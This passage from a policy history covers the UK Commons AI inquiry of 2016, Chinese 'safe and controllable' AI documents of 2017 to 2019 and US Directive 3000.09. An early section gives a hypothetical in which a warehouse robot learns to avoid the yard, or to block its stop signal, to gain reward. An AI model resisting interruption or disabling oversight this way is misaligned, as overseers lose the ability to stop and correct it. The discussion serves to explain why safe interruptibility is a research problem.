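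Osborne added that there was now some progress, and the MPs gave two examples, both from June 2016. One was work at DeepMind and Oxford on systems that people can safely interrupt. The other was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which they described in one sentence without naming any of its five problems. An annex about their visit to DeepMind presents one of the five, safe exploration, as a way to keep AI "within defined constraints", but doesn't mention that the danger comes from a system trying things out to learn.

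The White House report quoted all five problems but explained them badly, as a lack of common sense. The MPs' report did not make that mistake, but only because it explained almost nothing, so someone who read it alone would not learn that an AI system can have the wrong objective.

Neither paper fits well under verification, where the MPs put them. To verify a system, engineers need a correct statement of what it should do. Three of the five problems arise when engineers don't have one or can't check the system against it often. Interruption is for cases where the checks have already missed something.

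### What it takes to interrupt a learning system

The MPs called the DeepMind and Oxford work a "kill switch", a name they took from a BBC News story. They described it as code that lets human overseers interrupt a system "repeatedly and safely", without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The name makes the problem sound easier than it is, because every computer has an off switch and the hard part is controlling what a learning system learns from being switched off.

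Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points an hour for moving boxes in the yard and 8 for moving them indoors. Lorries use the yard, so the overseer has to stop the robot there about half the time. If the robot counts stopped time as time without reward, it averages only 5 points an hour in the yard, so it learns to stay indoors, even though the overseer only wanted it to stop for lorries.

The robot could also learn something worse. If it happens to discover that it can block the stop signal, working in the yard is worth 10 points again. Blocking the signal then earns more than working indoors or working in the yard with the signal on, so a robot that prefers 10 points to 8 or 5 will block it, even if it has no desire to survive and no resentment of its overseer.

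One general remedy is to exclude interruptions from what the system learns from. If the robot treats the stopped hours as missing data, it still values the yard at 10 points with the signal working, and it gains nothing by blocking the signal. This addresses resistance learned from experience, but a more capable system might work out in advance that it can't finish a task while switched off, and designers would have to remove that reason for resisting too. Interruption also depends on someone paying attention, which was missing in Tempe two years later.

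The British MPs, unlike the White House drafters, mentioned that a system might learn to avoid control. But they didn't ask what this implied for more capable systems or recommend any research on it.

### The hearing of 24 May

Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the committee until July, opened the hearing by quoting Elon Musk's description of AI development as "summoning the demon". Jennings told her that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Later Graham Stringer apologised for asking what he called the "Terminator" question. He wanted to know whether AI might get out of control, "even in the middle distance", like the weapons system in the film, which becomes self-aware and turns on people.

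Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought it unwise to rule anything out over a very long time. But he said going "too much down the sci-fi route" distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime. When Stringer pressed them about the more distant future, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK replied that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

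Nelson's answer assumes that people will stay in control of the machine, which is what Stringer was asking about. Regulators can deal with a system that people are able to inspect, correct and withdraw, but people can no longer correct or withdraw a machine that has got out of control. The film also made the risk easier to dismiss, because its machine is self-aware and hostile, and the witnesses could honestly say that nothing like it was near. But a system can competently pursue a badly chosen goal without being self-aware or hostile.

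Jim Dowd came closer to the technical problem when he asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, with a complete ban on harming people that overrides every other instruction. Buckingham replied that Asimov's stories explore how the laws fail, and Nelson mentioned five principles that a research council workshop had written to replace them. Neither said whether engineers could do it. Engineers would first have to define "harm" as something a machine can measure, and researchers could not yet do that reliably even for a robot that might knock over a vase.

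Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, on the second panel, took the long term more seriously. He said that across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, though they also know it better than outsiders do. His figures fit poorly with Jennings's reassurance, since most of the MPs could expect to be alive in 2040, but Jennings was talking about machines out of control, while Cotton-Barratt was talking about machines as capable as people.

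Cotton-Barratt told the MPs that it was too early to attempt definitive answers to the long-term questions, and he did not ask for laws about superintelligence. He wanted them to make sure that their rules for present systems would remain robust to "quite radical improvements in capabilities", because rules are hard to change once people have got used to them. This modest request answers the White House's argument that policy should be almost the same whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified, since the government might regulate the same products in both cases and still write the rules differently.

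When Blackwood asked whether it was too early to study how to verify such systems, Cotton-Barratt said that for most technologies it would be, because research gets easier as a technology approaches and people can work with things that exist. He thought AI was an exception only because its effects might be so extreme. Early research may still turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine, but his argument is that the risk is worth taking.

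Chris Green, an MP, brought up "value alignment" between AI systems and "our moral codes". Cotton-Barratt replied that many people worried about the longer term were working on this for systems too powerful for people to fully understand and monitor, and that they were still drawing up research agendas. At the end, he said that reasonable people disagreed about whether aligning machines with human interests would be easy or hard, and that the government shouldn't assume it would be easy. He suggested that the government support academic research or carry out its own studies.

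### Human control over weapons

Cotton-Barratt shared the panel with Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns against weapons that cause unnecessary harm. The Ministry of Defence had said that British weapons would always be under "human control". Moyes wanted the control to be "meaningful" and used three cases to show why the word was needed.

In the first of three cases, a person picks a particular object and the weapon strikes it. In the second, the person chooses a type of object within a limited area, and the weapon strikes any it finds there. In the third, the weapon carries a broad list of target types and searches a large area for a long time. A person switched the weapon on in all three cases, so a ministry could claim human control in each. But in the third, the commander can't predict where the weapon will strike, so can't judge whether the attack is lawful or proportionate.

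Moyes's analysis also applies to other machines. Control depends on how well the person in charge can foresee what the system will do, as well as on who starts it. Cotton-Barratt drew a similar conclusion for AI in general, suggesting that systems could make small decisions alone but that a person should be "meaningfully in the loop" for important enough ones.

The MPs reported the dispute over weapons fairly, including Article 36's request that officials explain what they meant by control. They left out Cotton-Barratt's wider principle and made no recommendations about weapons.

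### From the evidence to the report

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee kept little of Cotton-Barratt's evidence on powerful AI beyond his praise for Britain. He had told the MPs that a "small but growing research community" was studying the effects of more general and powerful AI, and that the UK was "world-leading in this". The committee quoted both remarks, but as evidence that Britain was well placed to establish good governance of robotics and AI. In its conclusions, it described the UK as "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI", without mentioning the long-term subject in which Cotton-Barratt thought Britain led.

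The MPs also used his argument for thinking about a distant danger to support thinking about present ones. He said that transformative AI deserved attention "even if it is still some decades off". They cited this answer in a footnote to a passage where they wrote that some effects may be decades away but others, like driverless cars, have already arrived, so the legal and ethical questions deserve attention now.

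*The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a written submission of April 2016 by Huw Price, a philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dealt only with the long term. It described how I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, later tried to estimate the monetary value of an ultra-intelligent machine. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100 thousand million pounds, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or 10¹⁷ pounds. He called this a "mega-Keynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the effect could be equally large but negative.

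Price also thought that AI was heading this way by default. Nobody knows how far there is to go, but each advance is valuable to companies and armies, so somebody will make it. He wrote that general AI might be only "decades away", and warned against leaving the issue to another generation because it seemed too hard or too much like science fiction. The White House report used nearly the same estimate as a reason to wait.

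The MPs cited Price's submission in a footnote to support the statement that general AI does not exist yet. They opened their report with Turing's hope, from 1950, that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Price had also sent them Turing's 1951 remark that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", but they did not use it.

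| Evidence | What the MPs did with it |
|---|---|
| Surveyed experts give even odds of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050 (Cotton-Barratt) | Softened to a "continuing debate" about when or whether |
| Rules should stay robust if systems become far more capable (Cotton-Barratt) | Left out of the conclusions |
| Nobody should assume that aligning AI with human interests is easy (Cotton-Barratt) | Left out of the safety discussion and the conclusions |
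| People need better tools for understanding how systems decide (Cotton-Barratt) | Kept, with medicine and finance as the main examples |
| Britain should have a commission like the one on IVF (Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and others) | Kept, as a permanent body |
| A standing body should focus explicitly on the long term (Price) | Proposed a standing body without that focus |

Distance in time doesn't fully explain these choices. According to the Oxford Martin School (2016), the MPs had evidence from its researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation in the next 10 to 20 years. That was also an uncertain forecast about the 2020s and 2030s, yet the committee gave employment and skills a chapter and its first recommendation. Jobs had some advantages as a subject, since voters cared about them and a government could respond in an obvious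 way, by training people. A government could also have paid for alignment research, as Cotton-Barratt suggested, but far fewer witnesses asked the MPs for that.

The drafters had clearly seen the sharper wording, since the MPs themselves had asked about machines out of control and value alignment. They therefore chose to leave these subjects out, though their reasons are unknown. They may have believed the first panel or feared looking silly. When the report came out, interim chair Tania Mathias told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars* (Wired-Gov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016), though the long-term questions in the evidence had little to do with *Star Wars*.

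### The proposed Commission on AI

The committee's main recommendation on governance was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments" and set out principles for developing and using AI. Its members would include engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public.

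Several witnesses had asked for something like this. The Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and their allies wanted a "Warnock-Style" commission, modelled on the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Jennings praised the same model because the inquiry had led to a permanent regulator and had worked better than the handling of genetically modified crops, where nobody engaged the public early enough. The innovation charity Nesta had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission.

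Price's version of the commission would have worked under the government's chief scientific adviser and monitored the long-term future of AI. He wanted that focus written in from the beginning, because otherwise long-term issues would "always be pushed aside in favour of short-term concerns". The MPs gave their Commission a list of concerns that included bias, transparency, privacy and safety. It could have studied superintelligence under "potential developments", but it was not required to, and the short-term subjects would have taken up its time.

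The proposed Commission would advise the government on any regulation needed "on limits to [AI's] progression", a phrase that goes further than anything in the White House report. Read literally, it means that a public body might one day recommend limits on how far AI should advance. The MPs didn't explain what they had in mind, and they thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field.

The witnesses disagreed about how soon AI should be regulated. Nelson expected AI to eventually need something like the Civil Aviation Authority, with proper investigation of accidents, and the roboticist Alan Winfield thought this kind of oversight was why people trusted airlines. Buckingham and the trade body techUK feared that early rules would stifle the industry. Jennings argued that the government should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying methods, since a driverless car and a speech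 recogniser may share a method but carry very different risks. His approach makes sense for narrow systems, but the maker of a general system might face no rules while building it, because such a system has no particular use until somebody gives it one.

### The government's replies and the Lords inquiry

When the committee proposed the Commission, it already had a grievance against the government. A minister had promised a leadership council for robotics in March 2015, but the council still didn't exist. When the MPs asked why, officials replied that "things have moved on since then".

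The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* records that the Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed Commission nine days after the report came out, and that the government responded on 16 January 2017. The next day the Royal Society (2017) published the reaction of Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who chaired its joint project with the British Academy on data governance. They welcomed "the government's signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation for AI. They gave phones, smart meters, toys and gadgets as examples of the technology.

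These are data problems, and at this stage British officials and their advisers often treated AI as a data problem too. The MPs had wanted their Commission to work closely with a planned Council of Data Ethics. When one of them asked Cotton-Barratt whether AI needed its own ethics council, he said that data ethics might be the right foundation for now, because the algorithms were much the same, but that the question might need revisiting in a few years if AI became more sophisticated. A body responsible for data can ask who collected it, who consented and whether the results are fair, but it has no particular reason to ask whether a system would resist being switched off.

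Parliamentarians did discuss the long-term danger outside the select committees. On 19 July 2017 two all-party groups organised a meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?", chaired by Martin Rees, the astronomer and co-founder of CSER. The APPG for Future Generations' record of the event, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, lists Nick Bostrom and Ed Felten among the speakers. Felten had helped to run the White House's AI work and had since returned to Princeton. All-party groups are informal, and ministers don't have to reply to what is said at their meetings.

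The House of Lords had meanwhile set up a select committee on AI alone, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones. Simon Beard of CSER had written to the Commons in 2016 about the uncertainty in evaluating AI's long-term risks. His evidence to the Lords, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), opens with AI's benefits. Beard argues that the committee should care about how these benefits are shared as well as how large they are. This was a reasonable way to address a committee considering the whole technology, and it shows that researchers from a centre for existential risk did not always begin with extinction when they wrote to politicians.

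The Lords published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018 and received the government's response on 28 June (UK Parliament, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The ministers Gyimah and James (2018) called the report "well-informed and responsibly sensitive" to AI's many implications in their covering letter. Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) describes the response as broadly supportive. The government was relying on three new bodies to make Britain a global leader in AI: the AI Council, a government Office for Artificial Intelligence, and a centre for data ethics and innovation. These did not include the Commission that the MPs had proposed in 2016.

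The Lords debated their report on 19 November 2018. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) reproduces the official record, including the minister's reply. He acknowledged that Lord Clement-Jones had given the government "a mixed scorecard", though he had also called it a good start. The minister reported that the AI Council now had a chair, but the government had yet to set up the council itself.

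## "Safe and controllable" AI in Chinese documents, 2017 to 2019

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for AI on 20 July 2017, the day after the all-party meeting in London on making AI safe for humans. The plan called for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way, a phrase officials still use. At a conference in Zhejiang province in November 2025, senior officials asked for legal red lines, ethics guidelines and technical standards to keep AI developing that way, according to China Daily (2025).

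In some Chinese documents, "safe and controllable" means what an English reader would expect from the accident framing, that engineers make a system reliable and a person can stop it. In others, it refers to control over the supply of computer chips or over AI's effects on employment.

### *Anquan* and *kekong*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. A car with failing brakes has an *anquan* problem, and so does a car with hacked software. Officials also use the word for the security of the nation and its political system.

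Translators therefore have to choose between "safe" and "secure". DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, uses "safe" in the formula near the beginning of its *Full Translation* (2017) of the 2017 plan and "secure" in later sentences. The Chinese text has *anquan* each time. Some English versions use both words together. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, refers to "safety and security risks".

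*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable" and, like the English word, doesn't specify who controls what. It can refer to an operator's ability to correct a machine or switch it off. It can also refer to a government's control over AI's effects on society through regulation of its uses, or to a country's control over its supply of technology, so that no foreign government or company can cut it off. Only the first meaning matches what the White House drafters and the British MPs meant.

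In Chinese technology policy before 2017, "secure and controllable" mostly concerned domestic control of supply and networks. The worry about supply went back to at least 2006, when the State Council wrote in a plan for science and technology that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in areas vital to the economy and national security. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* quotes the plan.

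The related phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) is more explicit about supply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates it as "autonomously controllable". The autonomy is meant to be China's, though an English reader of AI policy could easily take the phrase to mean a machine that acts alone but stays under control. When President Xi Jinping used the phrase in 2025 about AI hardware and software, Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* explained it as a call for independence from foreign suppliers.

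### The plan of July 2017

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), or New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, is mainly about catching up with other countries and then overtaking them. China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. An office in the Ministry of Science and Technology would carry out the plan. Unlike a British select committee, the State Council was instructing its own ministries.

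China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (2017) warns that AI may disrupt employment, challenge law and social ethics, invade privacy and strain international relations. Most of its safety measures are near the end, among the "guarantee measures". It calls for systematic methods for testing AI, a test platform that covers many fields, and safety certification for products. Evaluators would assess a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability as well as its performance. The plan also calls for an early warning system and ways to deal with emergencies that involve AI.

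Under the plan, regulators would supervise algorithms from design to use, and designers would be accountable for their part. This goes further than Nick Jennings's advice to the British MPs to regulate only the uses of AI. But the plan doesn't describe what regulators should look for in a design.

Some of the drafters' reasons for wanting safe AI were the same as those given in Pittsburgh. They wanted safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots soon, in order "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". Other reasons had little to do with malfunctions. The section on supervision begins with AI's effects on national security and the protection of secrets. Elsewhere the drafters recommended AI as a security tool, because it could track changes in "group cognition" and psychology and so help maintain social stability.

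Like the White House, the State Council distinguished near-term from long-term concerns, telling officials to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Its plan does not mention superintelligence, which the White House had deferred.

The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control when it mentions "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which appears next to safety supervision in a list of problems for countries to study together. *Yihua* ("alienation") is the usual Chinese translation of Marx's term for a condition in which the things people make come to dominate them. The phrase may therefore refer to robots that turn against their makers, but it could also mean that people would grow apart as machines took over more of their lives. The plan doesn't define the term and leaves it out of the detailed research topics.

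General AI appears among those topics as something to build. One item is mathematical models and theories of general AI based on data. Another goal in the plan is hybrid systems of people and machines whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. A person stays "in the loop" in these systems because the combination is expected to be more intelligent. Owen Cotton-Barratt had used nearly the same phrase in London to describe a safeguard on important decisions.

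The American research plan had also recommended work on general AI, but unlike the Chinese plan, it included a paragraph about keeping very capable systems true to their designers' goals.

### The industry ministry's action plan

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued an action plan that turned part of the national plan into targets for 2018 to 2020. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), by 2020 face recognition should be correct more than 90% of the time in complex, moving scenes. Chinese speech recognition should average 96% accuracy, and systems that read medical images should miss fewer than 1% of cases.

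The ministry's safety measures were also practical. It wanted to evaluate the reliability and safety of important products and to have a third-party testing platform by 2020. It also wanted devices to cope better with "complex, unexpected, and extreme conditions", which is close to the American drafters' concern about the open world, and drones to keep out of restricted airspace automatically.

Most of the remaining measures concern cybersecurity. Companies making products such as smart cars and smart home devices would build shared collections of vulnerabilities, risks and past cases. The White House wanted carmakers to share similar incident data, but here the typical incident is an attack, so the collections would not necessarily include a car that hit someone because its software was badly designed.

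The action plan does not mention loss of control or AI more advanced than the products it covers. This omission is weak evidence about what the ministry believed, because a three-year industrial plan that includes a target for smart televisions is unlikely to discuss superintelligence.

### The standardisation white paper of January 2018

A month later, a white paper on technical standards raised concerns much closer to the researchers' own. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry, compiled it with guidance from the national standards administration, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*. More than 30 academic and industrial organisations took part. Such a white paper proposes standards and has no legal force, but the people who write it often write the standards too.

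The safety section of DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) starts from the fact that a running AI system needs no further instructions from a controller. The system's decisions "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity", and its designers may be unable to predict the risks.

The drafters then compared AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear programme needs expensive facilities, which a government can find and guard. They wrote that anyone with the right skills, a computer and an internet connection can make AI products anywhere, and that the spread of the programs is hard to track. CNAS (2019), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes a private roundtable where a scholar from a Chinese military think tank made a similar point. He thought arms control for AI would be uniquely difficult because the technology was cheap and hard to monitor.

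The drafters thought ordinary controls would not work, so they wanted regulators to rely more on ethics. They argued that because a system's initial settings influence its later behavior, its design goals should be consistent with "the interests, ethics, and morals of most humans", so that its algorithms could make relatively safe decisions even in different environments.

This explanation focuses on goals, unlike the White House's remark about common sense. But a system with good goals may still make unsafe decisions in a new environment because of distributional shift. The document also did not explain how engineers should put the interests of most humans into a program, the problem that value-learning research was trying to solve.

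The white paper's remedy also doesn't fit the danger it describes. If anyone can build a harmful system in secret, an ethical requirement affects only the builders who accept it. Elsewhere the white paper calls for regulating and assessing systems that may threaten human life, but a regulator would still have to find them first.

The document cited the American research plan as an example of how developed countries were competing over technology, talent and standards, but did not discuss the plan's section on safety. It warned readers against "superficial press speculation" about AI, much as the American researchers' associations had in 2016. It also discussed risks from the state, including the harm officials could do by misusing the personal data that AI makes easier to collect.

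### The security white paper of September 2018

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which CNAS calls an influential government think tank, published a white paper on AI *anquan* in September 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) mostly translates *anquan* as "security", but uses "safe" or "safety" in a few places. "Security" suits most of the white paper, but some of the risks it describes are accidents.

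CAICT's researchers divided the subject into risks, applications and management. The table shows the six kinds of risk.

| Kind of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses and back doors in networks and machine learning software |
| Data | Biased or altered training data, leaks of private information |
| Algorithms | Faulty models, decisions that nobody can explain |
| Information | Harmful content that AI spreads |
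| Society | Unemployment, ethical harm, physical injury |
| The nation | Threats to the military and the political system |

Most of the accidents that Amodei and colleagues described would fall under the scheme's data or algorithm categories. The researchers also listed poor robustness and "weak adaptability to uncertain environments" as weaknesses of deep learning. Accidents are only a small part of the scheme, which extends to the survival of the political system.

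For CAICT, AI security also includes using AI to detect malware, manage financial risk, censor harmful content and monitor public opinion. A censorship program that does what its makers intended therefore counts as an improvement in *anquan*. It would not be an accident under the 2016 definition either, but the people it silences might well consider it harmful.

The researchers were explicitly concerned about supply. They thought China's AI industry had many applications but weak foundations, and they wanted the country to solve the "stranglehold" problem in basic technology, meaning sensors, chips and basic algorithms. One of their six headings for managing AI security is "controllable ecology", meaning an industry that can guide its own development and has removed its bottlenecks.

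The white paper also covers a more familiar kind of AI safety. CAICT's researchers placed their work in a history that runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 with support from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The researchers wanted to make AI more consistent with human values, avoid an arms race, and share the economic benefits with everyone, all of which are also aims in the Asilomar list.

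In their advice on international cooperation, they wanted scientists to make AI decisions more robust and secure and also to promote "a move from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence". They did not treat progress towards general AI as a reason for caution, and evidently expected the two kinds of research to go together. Better robustness would make a general system less likely to fail by mistake, but would not by itself give it the right goals.

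### Xi Jinping and the Politburo

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, a group of the Communist Party's top leaders, held a study session on AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official account explains that an expert lectures to the leaders at these sessions, which the leadership can also use to send signals to lower officials. The lecturer at this session was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor on the committee advising the government on its 2017 plan.

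The preface to the *AI Security Standardization White Paper* (2020), a standards committee's paper translated by CSET, includes part of what Xi said about risk. He wanted officials to identify AI's potential risks and guard against them, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure "the security, reliability, and control of artificial intelligence". This looks like the 2017 formula again, with "security" where DigiChina had written "safe".

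Xi was at least as interested in China having its own supply of AI technology. According to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*, he wanted China to occupy "the high ground of AI core technology" and keep that technology firmly in its own hands. When he discussed risk, he mentioned national security immediately before control, and he did not refer specifically to a machine that resists its operators.

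DigiChina's *Forum* points out that the fullest public account of the session was a report by Xinhua, the state news agency. The leaders may have discussed more than Xinhua reported, so the public record cannot show that nobody raised the subject.

### The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019

On 25 May 2019 a group of research institutes, universities and companies published the Beijing AI Principles. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industrial league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

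The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) ends with a principle on long-term planning. It encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, general AI and superintelligence. The State Council had left these risks out in 2017. The principle also asks for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. A German journal of data protection reprinted the wording in October 2019.

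In the terms used for the American documents, the Beijing AI Principles adopt the risk. They present it as a subject for research, without calling it science fiction or giving a date before which nobody need worry. The relevant principle is two sentences long, like the long-term paragraph in the American research plan, but less technical. The American plan lists value learning and confinement, while the Beijing AI Principles do not specify which research is wanted, who should pay for it, or what a strategic design might be.

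*Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019), an article in the technology publication TechNode, praised the principles for acknowledging general AI and superintelligence. It found them more substantial than the OECD's principles of the same month, which seemed "bland" by comparison, but noted that they lacked concrete steps. It also took their publication in English as an invitation to an international discussion. The principles were therefore addressed partly to foreigners, whom the drafters may have hoped to reassure.

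These were not central government rules, but the Beijing Academy, a non-profit institute, has backing from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing, according to Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. Jeff Ding (2019), who had translated the safety section of the standardisation white paper, doubted in *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* that the academy was contributing much to research. His self-described "cynical take" was that it partly existed to let bureaucrats believe they were doing exciting things with AI. Even if he was right about its research, the academy could give a principle some prestige by publishing it.

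### The national principles of June 2019

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the Beijing principles, which mention superintelligence. He also belonged to the national expert committee advising the government on AI governance, which issued its own principles three weeks later. New America's *Translation* of the national text lists him among the committee's members, along with academics and with executives from JD.com and the face recognition company Megvii.

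The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee published *新一代人工智能治理原则* (Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence) on 17 June 2019, after collecting suggestions online, discussing drafts with experts and consulting more widely. The office in charge of the 2017 plan had set up the committee. The principles had a stronger official standing than the Beijing text, but they are aspirations rather than rules with penalties.

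The eight principles cover harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and control, shared responsibility, open cooperation and agile governance. The preamble repeats the aim of making AI safe, reliable and controllable, and the fifth principle is named *anquan kekong* ("safety and control"). The phrase had earlier read like a rule about buying computers, but by 2019 it appeared alongside fairness and privacy in a list of ethical principles.

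The first principle is that AI should conform to human values and ethics and promote harmony between people and machines. People should also avoid mistaken use of AI, and must not abuse it or use it maliciously. This separates error from ill intent, as the 2016 definition does, but here the error is the user's. If a robot cleans an office badly because its designers gave it the wrong reward, the user has made no mistake, so the failure falls under the requirement that AI conform to human values.

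### What officials meant by "controllable"

Specialists on Chinese policy have since argued over how closely the concerns in these documents match Western worries about AI. Some read "controllable" as anticipating the fear that humans would lose control of AI, while others think it mainly meant control by the state, including control over supply.

| Document | Phrase in translation | Control over what |
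|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | "applications are secure and controllable" | Unclear, in a sentence about leading in theory and technology |
| State Council plan, 2017 | "the sphere of secure and controllable" | AI's effects on employment and ethics |
| Standardisation white paper, 2018 | "another approach must be found to control AI technology" | A technology that anyone can build |
| Security white paper, 2018 | "secure and controllable development of key technologies" | The supply of sensors, chips and algorithms |
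| Security white paper, 2018 | "within the controllable range" | The effects of new technology on industry and society |
| Xi's remarks, 2018 | "the security, reliability, and control" | Unclear, next to national security |

Where the context makes their meaning clear, these phrases refer to control over supply, the spread of the technology or its social effects. None of them clearly means that a person can stop a machine. This favours the second reading, at least for 2017 and 2018.

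Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, give a reason to expect this. They argue that Chinese AI policy since 2017 has had to balance control against growth, and that the balance shifts with how China sees its own technology and economy. In 2017 the State Council thought China was behind in chips, algorithms and talent. A government in that position worries about depending on foreigners and has less reason to worry that its own machines will soon become too capable.

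"Controllable" meant more than state control, though. The industry ministry wanted products that could handle unexpected conditions, and the standards experts worried about decisions with no controller and about machines' goals. The standards committee that quoted Xi issued a white paper in October 2019, and CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* describes its subject as both "security and safety". The white paper raised the possibility that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves, which is how the intelligence explosion that the White House had described three years earlier would begin. So some people who advised the government were thinking about loss of control, even if the official formula did not express it.

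Later texts made the first reading more plausible. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), a set of ethical norms for AI, explained "controllable and trustworthy" to mean that people have the right to stop an AI system at any time and that AI always remains under human control. By September 2025, a new version of China's AI safety framework explicitly addressed loss of control (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

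The 2017 plan suggests that the ministry gave an old phrase a new meaning in 2021, rather than spelling out what everyone had meant from the start. Where the plan describes what should stay "controllable", it refers to jobs and ethics.

Matt Sheehan has argued that the vague official term for "AI safety" has come to include international concerns, including existential risk. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports his view and advises caution, particularly about Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's claim that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. Both views have support in the early documents. *Anquan* was broad enough for officials to add loss of control later without changing the wording. Because the term is so broad, a foreigner who hears a Chinese official promise *anquan* may also be agreeing to something quite different.

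## Reliable and governable AI in US defence policy, 2018 to 2019

In US defence policy, control over AI has a narrower meaning than in the Chinese documents of the same years. In October 2019 a board that advises the Pentagon proposed that military AI should be "governable", meaning that a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and that people or automatic safeguards should be able to switch it off. The idea draws partly on machine learning research, but US defence officials had been writing rules about unintended behaviour by machines since 2012.

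### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, predates "Concrete Problems" by three and a half years. One of its purposes is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as a weapon firing on people its operators did not mean to attack. Better testing lowers the probability of a failure, while a smaller warhead or a shorter patrol limits the consequences. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

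The Federation of American Scientists quoted the directive's causes of failure, which include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, weak communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. The quoted causes do not include a wrong objective. The 2016 definition of an accident would exclude cyberattacks, but military engineers treat sabotage as a kind of weapon failure because an army has to expect the enemy to interfere with its weapons.

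The directive's main policy, reproduced in Wittes (2012), is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also go through rigorous verification and validation, and realistic tests.

This does not mean that a person must approve every attack, though many people, including officers, think it does. In February 2021 a colonel responsible for defences against drones said that the policy required a human "within the decision cycle". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, replied that "he is simply wrong" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and it sets conditions for developing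 such weapons. Richard Moyes's third case in London, a weapon that searches a large area for a long time, could satisfy the policy if officials thought that the commander had exercised enough judgment beforehand.

The directive is also about autonomy rather than AI, and a system can have one without the other. In the 1980s the Air Force worked on two drones, Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, that would have attacked radars by themselves. They contained no AI but would count as autonomous weapons. The Navy's Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship that looks for submarines, can use AI but carries no weapons, so it does not need the review by senior officials that the directive requires for some armed systems. By 2018 the department also wanted to use AI to choose whom to promote and to predict engine failures, and the directive did not cover those uses.

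### The AI strategy of 2018

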